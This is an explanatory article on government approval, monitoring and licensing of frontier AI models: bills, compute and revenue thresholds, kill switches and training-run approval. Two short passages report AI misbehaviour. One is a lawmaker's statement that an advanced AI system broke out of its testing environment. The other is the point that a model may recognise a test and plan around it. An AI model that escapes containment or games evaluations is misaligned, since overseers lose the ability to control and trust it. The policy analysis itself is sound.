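# Approval, monitoring and oversight of advanced AI systems

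## What approval and oversight of AI mean, and which laws and bills exist

Governments use approval and oversight of advanced AI to decide whether a developer may train or release a powerful AI system, monitor the system once people are using it, and intervene when something goes wrong. The debate is mostly about frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Many laws define these models by the amount of computation used in training, usually with a threshold of 10^26 operations.

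Governments have long exercised this kind of control over medicines, airliners and nuclear reactors, but their control over AI is patchy. The European Union and a few American states have laws on frontier models. The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law on 2 December 2026, when Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* on the argument over who should write one.

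### The oversight cycle

The proposals vary considerably in strictness, but most follow the same five steps. Lawmakers decide which models and companies the rules cover. Someone checks a model before release, and someone monitors it afterwards. An authority acts on the results of that monitoring. Regulators then revise the rules based on what they have learned, which may change the coverage, and the cycle repeats.

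The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act*, a bill from July 2026, contains all five steps. It covers developers who train models above the computing threshold, with heavier duties for the richest. A large developer would have to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document on how it finds and reduces catastrophic risks, including how it uses test results to decide whether to deploy a model or use it internally. An outside auditor would check every year whether the developer follows its framework. Officials would review the rules for frameworks at least once a year and the coverage thresholds at least every two years. They could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If training methods that need less computing power produced dangerous models below the computing threshold, Congress would have to lower it.

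The bill provides for emergency orders to act on a danger. The office of Lori Trahan (2026), one of the bill's two lead authors, explains that a developer could demand a quick hearing on such an order, and that the Secretary of Commerce would then bear the burden of justifying it.

Lawyers call oversight before release *ex ante* and oversight after release *ex post*. The boundary between them is unclear because a company may use a model internally for months before any customer sees it, and it keeps changing the model after launch. The FRONTIER Act addresses this by calling for a new review of catastrophic risk for a "substantial modification", such as a new feature or the publication of the model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces). The review takes place after the old version is released and before the new one is.

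Approval regulation is the strictest kind of ex ante oversight. It bars a company from selling a product, or in some versions even developing it, until a regulator approves it on the basis of required tests. The company must show that the product is safe, and if the regulator does nothing, the product stays off the market. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the developer may release a model unless the government steps in with reasons. People in this debate use "licensing" loosely for both, and also for pre-deployment evaluation, which tests a model's capabilities and safeguards before release but doesn't by itself give anyone the power to refuse approval.

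### Collingridge's dilemma

The standard argument against waiting to see what a technology does before regulating it comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that society can still control a technology early on, but nobody then knows enough about its harmful effects to justify the control. By the time the effects are clear, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and control has become slow and expensive. One of his examples is the car, whose most serious problem, according to an early British Royal Commission, was the dust it threw up from untarred roads.

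Collingridge's remedy is less famous than his dilemma. He wanted decision-makers to prefer choices they could later correct, and to keep the ability to change a technology even after it had spread. He did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem.

Supporters of approval and supporters of later enforcement each assume that one half of the dilemma can be overcome. The first group assumes that tests before release can reveal enough about a model to justify a refusal, and the second that a government will still be able to act once the harm shows. Whether the second assumption holds depends heavily on how the model is released. A developer can restrict or switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall copies of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. One bill comes close to applying Collingridge's remedy. The AI Kill Switch Act would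 require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), an announcement from Ted Lieu's office. The Department of Homeland Security would issue the orders and the companies would carry them out on their own machines, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*.

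Regulation of older industries combines approval before use with monitoring afterwards. In the United States, a drug company needs clearance before it tests a new compound on people, and it may not sell the drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has judged the trial results. Afterwards the company must report side effects, and the agency can demand new studies, add warnings or withdraw its approval. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies an aircraft's design after analysis, ground tests and flight tests, then collects reports of defects and issues binding orders for repairs. It can also ground a whole fleet, as it did in March 2019 after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which it had certified. Control starts earliest for nuclear plants, where the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses construction as well as operation. It also stations its own inspectors at the plants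 and can order a reactor to shut down. All three regulators keep monitoring after approval because they assume that approval will sometimes be wrong.

### From the licensing calls of 2023 to the bills of 2026

The idea of an "FDA for algorithms" goes back at least to 2017. It became a serious political proposal in 2023, the year after ChatGPT launched. The AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the technology industry, has collected the main statements. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can revoke the licence. He also wanted models to pass specific tests before deployment and to undergo independent audits. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, made the scholarly case the same year. It described a government licence to deploy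 a frontier model widely, and potentially to develop one, and pointed out that aviation, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking require similar permissions. It also cited a January 2022 poll in which 52 percent of Americans supported pre-approval of certain AI systems by a regulator.

Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, who favour light regulation, said licensing would lead to "technological stagnation" and lose America its lead. AI Now itself worried that approval might turn into box-ticking, draw attention away from powers that agencies already have, and give companies a chance to capture the regulator. The worry about capture has some force because a leading developer is among those asking for licensing.

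California's SB 1047 was the strictest early attempt at a state law. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frameworks by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the bill would have placed duties on developers, providers of computing power and auditors, and required a capacity for full shutdown. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

In 2025 the federal government turned against this approach. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July opened with a call to remove "red tape and onerous regulation". In June, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, the Commerce Department had renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Britain also renamed its institute, replacing "Safety" with "Security". In December 2025 an executive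 order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In February 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the White House told a Republican leader in Utah's senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a fellow Republican's frontier AI bill, and the bill died there.

Even so, lawmakers retreated more from requiring approval than from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. California's governor signed SB 53 in September, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December, after the legislature had passed it in June. Both laws are much less demanding than SB 1047. CSIS found that heavy state proposals had failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice had become law. It also found that the frameworks it compared share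 four duties: writing a safety framework, publishing it, assessing the risks and reducing them. CSIS sees this as an emerging consensus. A sceptic could reply that the states wrote into law roughly what the leading companies already did. Both states dropped compulsory outside evaluation, which not all of those companies wanted, from their bills before the governors signed them.

Pre-approval returned to the agenda in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model reportedly able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, and restricted access to it. The White House briefly considered a compulsory review before release, but settled for a voluntary one in June. That month, CSIS concluded that the kill switch had "lost traction", because none of the newer bills it examined in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contained one. On 23 July, two members of Congress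 introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House, which would go further than the state laws on at least this point.

### Where the laws and bills stand

None of the enacted laws requires developers to get government approval before releasing a frontier model. The laws require developers to document, disclose and report, and Illinois also requires outside evaluation. The federal executive order asks companies for early access to their models, but companies can decline.

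The FRONTIER Act has attracted the most attention of the federal bills, and its future is unsettled. It was introduced in the House on the same day as the AI Kill Switch Act and referred to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Its Republican author, Jay Obernolte, told Saxena in September that he hoped for a hearing in November (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). His Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, has begun to rewrite the bill.

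Trahan and Jay Obernolte disagree over state laws. The July text would bar states from placing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, and Obernolte's office presented the resulting "uniform national standard" as a main benefit of the bill. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a new version that would let stricter state laws survive. She had not released the full text ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) cite a Politico report that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. That has become more plausible since the midterm elections, which gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January.

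Also on 19 November, two Democrats and a Republican published the outline of a rival bill, the SAFE AI Act. According to Sara Jacobs's office in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the bill would include safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. It too would let states go further.

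Every bill now before Congress lapses when the session ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors who want to continue will have to reintroduce theirs. The table is current as of the start of December 2026.

| Law or bill | Place | Main mechanism | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Union | Risk assessment, risk reduction and incident reporting for the most capable general-purpose models | In force since August 2024; duties for general-purpose models apply since August 2025 |
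| SB 53 | California | Public safety framework and incident reports; outside evaluation optional | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | New York | Public safety protocol and incident reports within 72 hours | Law since December 2025; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| SB 315 | Illinois | Safety framework with compulsory outside evaluation | Approved by June 2026 |
| Executive Order 14409 | United States | Voluntary government access to models before release | Presidential order of June 2026 |
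| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | United States, House | Safety frameworks, yearly audits, licensed private verifiers, emergency orders | In committee since 23 July 2026; summary of Trahan's revision out on 19 November, full text still to come |
| SAFE AI Act | United States, House | Safety frameworks, incident reports, penalties, emergency power | Outline of 19 November 2026; no bill text yet |
| AI Kill Switch Act | United States, House | Duty to keep the ability to slow or shut down a model; Homeland Security orders | Before the House since 23 July 2026; not law |
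| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | United States, Senate | Compulsory federal testing programme as a condition of release | Before the Senate since September 2025; not law |
| AI Safety Board bill | United States, Senate | A federal safety board for AI | Proposal; not law |
| Ban Superintelligence Act | United States | Prohibition in place of a permit | Proposal; not law |

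## Deciding which AI systems are covered

A law on frontier models needs a test that separates them from other AI systems, and officials often have to apply it before anyone knows what a model can do. Lawmakers have tried four kinds of test, based on the computing power used to train a model, the money a company earns or spends, the model's measured abilities, and the purpose people use it for. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom requested in the month he vetoed SB 1047, calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and advises lawmakers to decide what a policy should achieve before they pick a number. For example, a law to stop AI from helping people build biological weapons needs a different test from a law against unfair hiring.

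### Training compute

Most laws and bills on frontier AI start with compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Its main advantage is that developers plan the number before training begins. An official could also check it against chip purchases and cloud bills without testing the model. California, New York and Illinois all set the threshold at 10^26 operations, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, a data policy think tank. The FRONTIER Act uses the same figure.

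Engineers estimate training compute with the formula C = 6ND, where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) the model trains on. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training software calculates how to adjust the parameters. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, so N counts only these active parameters.

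Take a hypothetical model with 500 billion active parameters and 30 trillion tokens of training text. All the figures in this example are illustrative:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 operations

The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, counts the computation used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other substantial modifications as well as the original training run. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, 10 percent below the bill's threshold of 10^26, then spends another 1.5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards good answers. The total rises to 1.05 × 10^26, which makes the model a frontier model under the bill. If the bill counted only the original run, the developer could avoid coverage by stopping that run just short of the threshold and doing the rest of the training afterwards.

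The bill's definition leaves other gaps. A company can train a small model on the answers of a much larger one, a technique called distillation, and the definition does not mention the compute that went into the larger model. If one company builds both, it is still a frontier developer because of the large model, but the duties that apply to each frontier model do not cover the small one. A company that distils a competitor's model may have no duties under the bill at all. The definition also leaves out the compute a model uses while answering, although many models do better on hard problems when they can work on them for longer. And it covers only "foundation models", which must be general in their output and adaptable to many tasks, so a specialised system for designing proteins would not be covered, whatever its size.

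A fixed threshold can also miss more dangerous systems as training methods improve. Suppose that a dangerous ability takes 10^26 operations to reach today. If efficiency triples every year, a developer will need only 10^26 ÷ 9, or about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, two years from now. If efficiency instead grows sixfold every year, the developer will need only 10^26 ÷ 36, or about 2.8 × 10^24. Both rates are hypothetical, but Ho and colleagues tried to measure the real one in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025).

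A lower threshold would take longer to become outdated. Bills by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause systems above 10^25 operations until a federal review process is running, according to Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. The EU AI Act also presumes that a general-purpose model above that level poses a "systemic risk". But if the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 each year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take fewer than 10^25 in about 25 months. If it falls by a factor of 6, that would happen in about 15 months. In the meantime, the lower threshold would cover many more models, including some that nobody has reason to fear.

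That second error also grows over time. As chips get cheaper, more companies can afford 10^26 operations, and models of that size become ordinary. The FRONTIER Act's power to raise the threshold would help with this, but not with falling training costs. Bommasani and colleagues go further and say policymakers should be able to replace the metric itself if it stops working.

### Revenue and spending

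A threshold based only on compute would put the same duties on a small research company as on one of the richest companies in the world, so most of the proposals add a financial test. The FRONTIER Act has three tiers, and each tier carries all the duties of the tiers below it, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties the tier adds |
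|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Public report on each new or substantially modified model at release; reports of critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Public safety framework; yearly audit; registration; regular reports on risks from internal use |
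| Very large frontier developer | A frontier developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) |

The dollar figures cover the previous 36 months and include a company's affiliates. The $1 billion averages about $333 million a year. A company checks its position on the first day of every month, so it can enter a tier mid-year. It then has at least 90 days to publish a framework.

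The bill counts spending on training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation however the company books it, so a company cannot shrink the total by treating that spending as a long-term investment. It also counts affiliates, which should stop a company from splitting itself up to avoid coverage. But the definition of an affiliate looks carelessly drafted. It mentions only control "through an intermediary", so a lawyer could argue that it leaves out a subsidiary that the parent owns directly.

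A larger gap arises because a developer counts as large only if it meets both the revenue test and the spending test. A laboratory funded by investors could spend $12 billion on AI in three years, but with revenue of only $30 million, it would stay in the lowest tier and not be required to have a safety framework or an audit.

Anthropic's proposal would cover that laboratory. It applies to developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts. But it would not cover a company that spends $400 million a year and earns $100 million, which the FRONTIER Act would treat as a large developer. Anthropic has since sent members of Congress a bill that Baker Botts describes as an early, private draft, so these figures may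 change.

The main test can also be a company's value. Representative Pramila Jayapal wants every AI company to hold a federal charter, and companies worth $1 billion or more would need theirs from Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). This would cover companies that never train a frontier model, though how many is unclear because her framework does not define "AI company". Valuation is also a poor guide to how dangerous a company's model is, since it can double in a funding round while the model stays the same.

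Revenue and spending show which developers can afford compliance and, roughly, which can afford to build a powerful system. They give no information about any particular model, so they work better for deciding how much a developer must do than whether a model needs attention at all.

### Measured capability

If the worry is what a model can do, the most direct approach is to measure that. President Trump's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told agencies to build a classified benchmarking process for "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the decision after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the government's civilian cybersecurity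 agency. The order contains no figure for compute or revenue. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the agencies had until 1 August 2026 to define "covered frontier model".

The definition could therefore cover a small, cheap model that is very good at breaking into computers, and would exclude an enormous model that is mediocre at it. This solves the problem of falling training costs, at least for cyberattacks. But the definition would also exclude a model that could help someone make a pathogen if that model is unremarkable at hacking.

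Publishing the test could show attackers which abilities the government fears most, and developers could tune their models to score just below the threshold. But keeping it classified leaves companies unsure whether their models will be covered. The order says the agencies will share assessments with developers only "as appropriate". A legal analysis on Mondaq concludes that this arrangement keeps the government flexible but makes it hard to know, in the near term, where the threshold will lie.

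Companies can most easily avoid the designation by not asking for it, because the order's framework is voluntary. The order also expressly rules out using the relevant section to create a compulsory licence. Mondaq's analysis suggests that companies may find it hard to refuse in practice, because they would risk national security scrutiny and damage to their reputation.

A compulsory capability test would be circular, since someone would have to test a model to find out whether the law requires testing it. A law can avoid this by using compute to decide which models need testing, and the test results to decide what happens next. The FRONTIER Act does something like this, but it lets each large developer choose the capability levels that count as dangerous, subject to minimum requirements that the Commerce Department would write. Two companies could therefore set different levels.

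### Use

Some laws cover AI systems based on how people use them, regardless of how powerful the model is. The EU AI Act classes certain uses as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, so even a simple program that sorts job applications can count as high-risk. Utah's failed HB 286 combined several tests. It would have covered developers that trained models with more than 10^26 operations and put the heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year. Those companies would also have needed a child protection plan for any chatbot with a million monthly users that minors could foreseeably reach, according to Broadband Breakfast.

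Tests of this kind cover harms that the frontier bills leave out. Under the FRONTIER Act, a catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A system that wrongly turns down thousands of loan applicants would not meet that definition. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, warned in a September paper that industry proposals mostly target catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). The FRONTIER Act largely leaves those harms for others to regulate, and its July text would let states keep regulating how companies and people use AI.

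Deciding which systems to cover by their use works poorly for the dangers that frontier laws address. A general-purpose model has no single use at release, and someone planning a cyberattack will not declare it. A developer can also forbid high-risk uses in its terms of service and argue that any customer who ignores them is responsible. That may be fair for hiring software, where the customer is a known business with a legal department, but it gives little protection against an anonymous criminal.

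### Models that stay inside the company

Rules that take effect when an AI system reaches the market don't cover the risks it poses during the months when only its developer uses it. For example, at the launch of the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, Representative Erin Houchin said that one of the country's most advanced AI systems had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week, according to Jay Obernolte's office.

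Under the bill, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A developer that keeps a model in-house therefore does not have to file a release report. But the bill covers internal use in other ways. A large developer must address internal use in its framework and must normally send the Commerce Department a summary of the resulting catastrophic risks every three months. For very large developers, the IVO must also examine internal use. Emergency orders can restrict internal use at any developer.

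The lowest tier gives the least protection because developers in it only have to report critical safety incidents. The financial test makes this worse by requiring both high spending and high revenue before stricter duties apply. A laboratory that sells nothing has little revenue, and such companies are the most likely to keep their best model to themselves. It could spend billions and still not have to report regularly on what that model does. Dropping the revenue test for companies above a certain level of spending would fix this.

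Executive Order 14409 has a similar weakness. A developer may ask the government to assess a model still in development, but the access period of up to 30 days comes before a planned release to "trusted partners". The order sets no schedule for a model that the developer does not plan to release.

Trahan's revision may add a trigger for one kind of internal use. According to the Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite, it would require disclosure and audits when AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, known as recursive self-improvement. Which companies it covers would depend heavily on how it defines that term, since AI already writes code at many companies and the human share of the work is hard to measure.

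### Small and open-weight developers

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act see its narrow coverage as a strength. Representative Franklin, a co-sponsor, said it focuses on "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models" and spares startups, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. A good argument for narrow coverage is that an audit a giant company can easily afford could ruin a small rival. The Center for Democracy & Technology paper warned of "regulatory moats", rules that protect established companies from competition.

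The sponsors narrowed the exemption for small companies. Their June discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would have excluded any developer with revenue of $50 million or less, as the Future of Privacy Forum noted. The July bill removed that exclusion from the lowest tier, so a company with little revenue that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations would have to at least publish a report at release and disclose serious incidents. This seems the better choice, because a developer's low revenue does not make its model safer.

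The bill has no special exemption for open-weight developers. Publishing a model's weights counts as deployment because it lets third parties copy the model. But a developer can publish a model below 10^26 operations without any duty under the bill, and based on the efficiency figures above, such models will probably become steadily more capable. If a later version of the law covers them, it will be too late to control the copies already made.

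Open weights also make it harder to say who the developer is. Suppose one company publishes the illustrative model of 9 × 10^25 operations, and a second company downloads it and trains it for another 1.5 × 10^25. The finished model exceeds the threshold, although the first company stayed below it and the second did only about 14 percent of the training. The bill adds the later training to the original run but does not say plainly whether the second company counts as having used the first company's compute. If so, a small company could become a frontier developer through a modest amount of fine-tuning. Otherwise, a model above the threshold could reach the public without any company counting as its frontier developer.

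## How approval before release would work

Lawmakers must also decide how much power the government has over a model covered by the law before its release. The weakest option only requires a developer to tell officials that a model is coming. The strongest makes it illegal to release the model, or even train it, without a licence. The options are easiest to tell apart by whether the developer can release the model if the government does nothing.

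### From notice to licence

Under a notice rule, the developer tells the government what it plans to do and then goes ahead. A filing rule adds a document that officials and outsiders can check, such as the public report the FRONTIER Act would require for each new frontier model. Neither rule lets anyone stop a release, but both give the government some warning and a record it can hold the company to.

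In a declaration of conformity, the developer tests its own system against the legal requirements and signs a statement that the system meets them. This is the usual route for high-risk systems under the EU AI Act. No official has to agree before the system goes on sale, so the declaration is only as reliable as the developer's tests. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) gives an example from 1937, when American drug companies chose their own tests. One company's laboratory checked a new liquid medicine for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody tested it for toxicity. The company shipped 633 crates of it, mainly for children with strep throat. The medicine contained a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died.

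Congress responded in 1938 by requiring drug companies to submit evidence of safety for review before sale. The FDA had 60 days to refuse. Amendments in 1962 extended this period to 180 days and required trials of effectiveness. The Senate's AI Safety Board bill would also use a review with a waiting period, set at 45 days. Under such a rule, the developer may go ahead if officials don't object in time.

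Under a waiting period, a developer may release a model unless the reviewers object in time, whereas a licence requires their approval first. The difference matters most when the reviewers are short of staff, because models they had not yet reviewed would be released under a waiting period but held back under a licence.

Companies could also accept such checks by contract, without a law. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes starting this way but concedes that a laboratory could withdraw, restructure or move abroad when stopping would threaten years of work. It concludes that lasting oversight of the most powerful systems will need a law that includes licensing.

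*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as a system in which the regulator requires a company to test its product before a later step, such as release, and uses the test data to decide whether the company may take some or all of that step. Many rules require tests without giving the regulator a veto, or restrict entry to a market without requiring tests. When a regulator has both powers, a company that wants approval will run the tests that the regulator finds convincing, and more of them than it would otherwise choose to. A company with other products in development also has a reason to behave well, because it will soon apply again.

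Two Senate proposals each contain about half of this definition. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would bar a developer from deploying an advanced system unless it takes part in a federal testing programme, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. This makes testing compulsory, but the developer only has to take part, so a bad result would not by itself keep a model off the market. The minimum penalty is about 22 percent of average yearly revenue for a company that only just reaches the FRONTIER Act's top tier, with revenue of $5 billion over three years. For a company earning ten times as much, it is about 2 percent, and paying it might cost less than a delay.

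The other proposal, a draft under negotiation in September 2026, would give the government a veto. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), a summary of a Reuters report, describes a duty on developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were leading the talks and had published no text by mid-September. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would hold or who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insists that developers work with government experts to test their models, which would combine testing with the veto. Even then, release would presumably stay legal unless the government objected.

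Salvador thinks this last difference matters little, because any regulator that can order a recall already controls releases in practice. That is plausible when a company runs the model on its own servers, but not when it publishes the weights.

### The steps of a licence

Salvador's *Certified Safe* describes a licence in enough detail to criticise. The proposal adapts the process that the Federal Aviation Administration uses to certify aircraft designs. A hypothetical Federal AI Administration would oversee any model that a developer plans to train with more than 10^26 operations. For most projects it would appoint a board of independent machine learning experts and senior agency officials.

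| Stage | What the developer submits | Who decides | What a refusal means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | The amount of compute it intends to use | The agency | Nothing to refuse yet; a model below the threshold normally leaves the process |
| Before training | An application for a Training Authorization | The board | Training may not begin |
| During training | Test results from partly trained versions; a plan of experiments; the final model | The board | The board can pause the run |
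| Before release | Experimental results, and arguments that the model meets each requirement | The board | The developer may not release the model as planned |
| After release | Further test results and incident reports | The agency | The agency can order a recall |

In its application to train, the developer describes the model's design, training data and planned use, and states how many operations each phase of training will take. It must also describe its safety measures and show that its data centres are secure enough to prevent theft of the model. It predicts how capable the model will be at several checkpoints, which are versions saved partway through training.

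These predictions let the board notice when a training run departs from the plan. Suppose a developer predicts that its half-trained model will solve 40 to 50 percent of a set of hard programming problems, and the model solves 70 percent. The developer would have to revise its later predictions and might have to strengthen its security. If the model matched the best model in the world a third of the way through training, the board could stop the run. A developer that underestimates its model therefore risks a pause, and one that overestimates it has to pay for protections it doesn't need. This gives developers a good reason to predict accurately, but only for abilities that someone has thought to measure.

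While the model trains, the agency writes a "Certification Basis", the list of requirements for release, and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one. The FAA can start its own lists for aircraft from precise federal rules. For example, an airliner's emergency lights must stay bright enough for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. The FAA then adds special conditions for unusual designs, such as the 32 for the Airbus A380.

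Nobody has written an equivalent rulebook for AI. Salvador wants its requirements to be specific, testable and comprehensive but does not supply them. He also warns that very specific requirements can create an illusion of safety, so early versions might rely more on general principles. The missing requirements are the scheme's greatest weakness, because everything else depends on them. Until they exist, the board would have to work out what "safe" means while a company with a finished model waits.

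After training, the developer would run the experiments and the agency would check them. The agency would have full access to the model, including its weights, and would repeat a sample of the experiments, ideally without telling the developer which ones. It is much less settled what such tests can prove about a model than what a flight test can prove about an aircraft.

A refusal at this stage need not be final. The board can ask for more evidence or conclude that the model cannot meet a requirement in its current form. The developer may then change the model, which means repeating many of the tests, or propose a narrower use that the requirement doesn't cover. Salvador expects developers may prefer to limit the use. A successful applicant receives a card that lists the permitted uses, and all other uses are illegal.

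A company that is refused approval still has the finished model. Having spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it, the company would have a strong reason to use it quietly for its own research. Salvador lists unapproved deployment, including internal use, as one of the five main obstacles to the scheme. The others are writing the requirements, designing reliable experiments for them, using a compute threshold that may not separate safe models from dangerous ones, and keeping the burden on innovation small.

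### Approving the training run

Approval before training deals with that obstacle by preventing the model from being built. This early check is less necessary for medicines because, as Carpenter and Ezell point out, there is little risk that anyone will seize a drug that fails its trials and use it for something else. A thief who copies a model's weights, however, can use them immediately. But officials deciding whether to approve a training run have only a plan and forecasts to judge, which is a disadvantage of acting so early.

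*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how a government could introduce approval requirements gradually. Companies would first notify the government of frontier training runs. As the risks grew, they would also have to submit an assessment before each run, covering the model's expected abilities, the company's security and its testing plans. Eventually a regulator would have to approve each run, as regulators already do for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. Control over release would develop similarly. Companies would share their own test results, then independent bodies would also test the models, and finally regulators could gain the power to refuse release.

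Salvador suggests that a government might introduce the two approvals in the opposite order, starting with approval for release and adding approval for training once models become more attractive to thieves. The advantage of Belfield's order is that giving notice of training burdens companies very little, but Salvador's would give the government a real veto sooner.

Requiring approval for training runs only works if companies can't hide them. Belfield therefore proposes usage reports from large data centres and, in time, inspections. One method sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. If a chip doesn't respond in time, it may be in use for an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing. Governments could also bar companies that break the rules from accumulating large numbers of advanced chips.

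This approach assumes that frontier training remains enormous and rare. Belfield expected that governments would need to watch only the five to ten biggest companies, and thought a training run in 2030 could use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4 and draw five gigawatts of power. A run that large would be hard to hide. But Belfield conceded that the case weakens if algorithms improve significantly or if companies learn to spread training across many sites. Because training keeps getting more efficient, requiring approval for it could control who gets a dangerous ability first but would do little about developers who reach it a few years later with much smaller runs.

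The proposed Ban Superintelligence Act would introduce training permits at the same time as its ban, without Belfield's gradual build-up. Officials would have to judge from a plan whether a training run might produce a system that the act forbids. Salvador's checkpoint predictions are one of the few tools available for this, but *Certified Safe* acknowledges that the methods behind them may miss abilities that appear suddenly.

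### Where the comparison with medicines breaks down

Carpenter, who has written a history of the FDA, and Ezell describe several conditions that allow approval to work for drugs. The regulator can identify the product and the company responsible for it, tell whether the company is developing and testing something, and measure the likely harms with established methods. The number of companies is also manageable. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that frontier AI meets these conditions yet, but they stress that it may in future.

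It's often unclear what a regulator would be approving. A drug remains the same molecule wherever doctors prescribe it, but a customer can retrain a model or build software around it that gives it new abilities. Nobody has a good rule for when such changes create a new product that needs its own approval. Such changes also make evidence harder to combine. The FDA can pool the experiences of thousands of patients because they all took the same drug, whereas reports about a model may cover hundreds of modified versions.

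Deciding which company should apply can be just as hard. A business that builds a product on someone else's model may change the risks considerably, but it often lacks the money, expertise and access to test the model properly. Doctors and the courts help control what happens after a medicine is approved. AI has few comparable professions, and the law on liability for it is still developing.

The most serious difficulty with testing is that the probabilities of many harms are unknown. Drug regulators know that medicines can damage the liver, and they can measure how often a particular medicine does. Economists speak of "Knightian uncertainty" when people can list the possible events but cannot assign probabilities to them. Carpenter and Ezell think AI may be worse, because nobody has thought of some of the possible harms. In red-teaming, testers try to make a model misbehave, but they mostly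 try things they have already imagined. Banking regulators had the same problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when their stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. *Who Can Say No?* adds that an AI system may recognise a test and plan around it, a problem that drug regulators never face.

Requiring tests also does not ensure that companies carry them out. By 2013, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies required for drugs approved in 2008, according to research that Carpenter and Ezell cite. Banks face much closer supervision. American agencies employed over 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and nothing similar exists for frontier AI.

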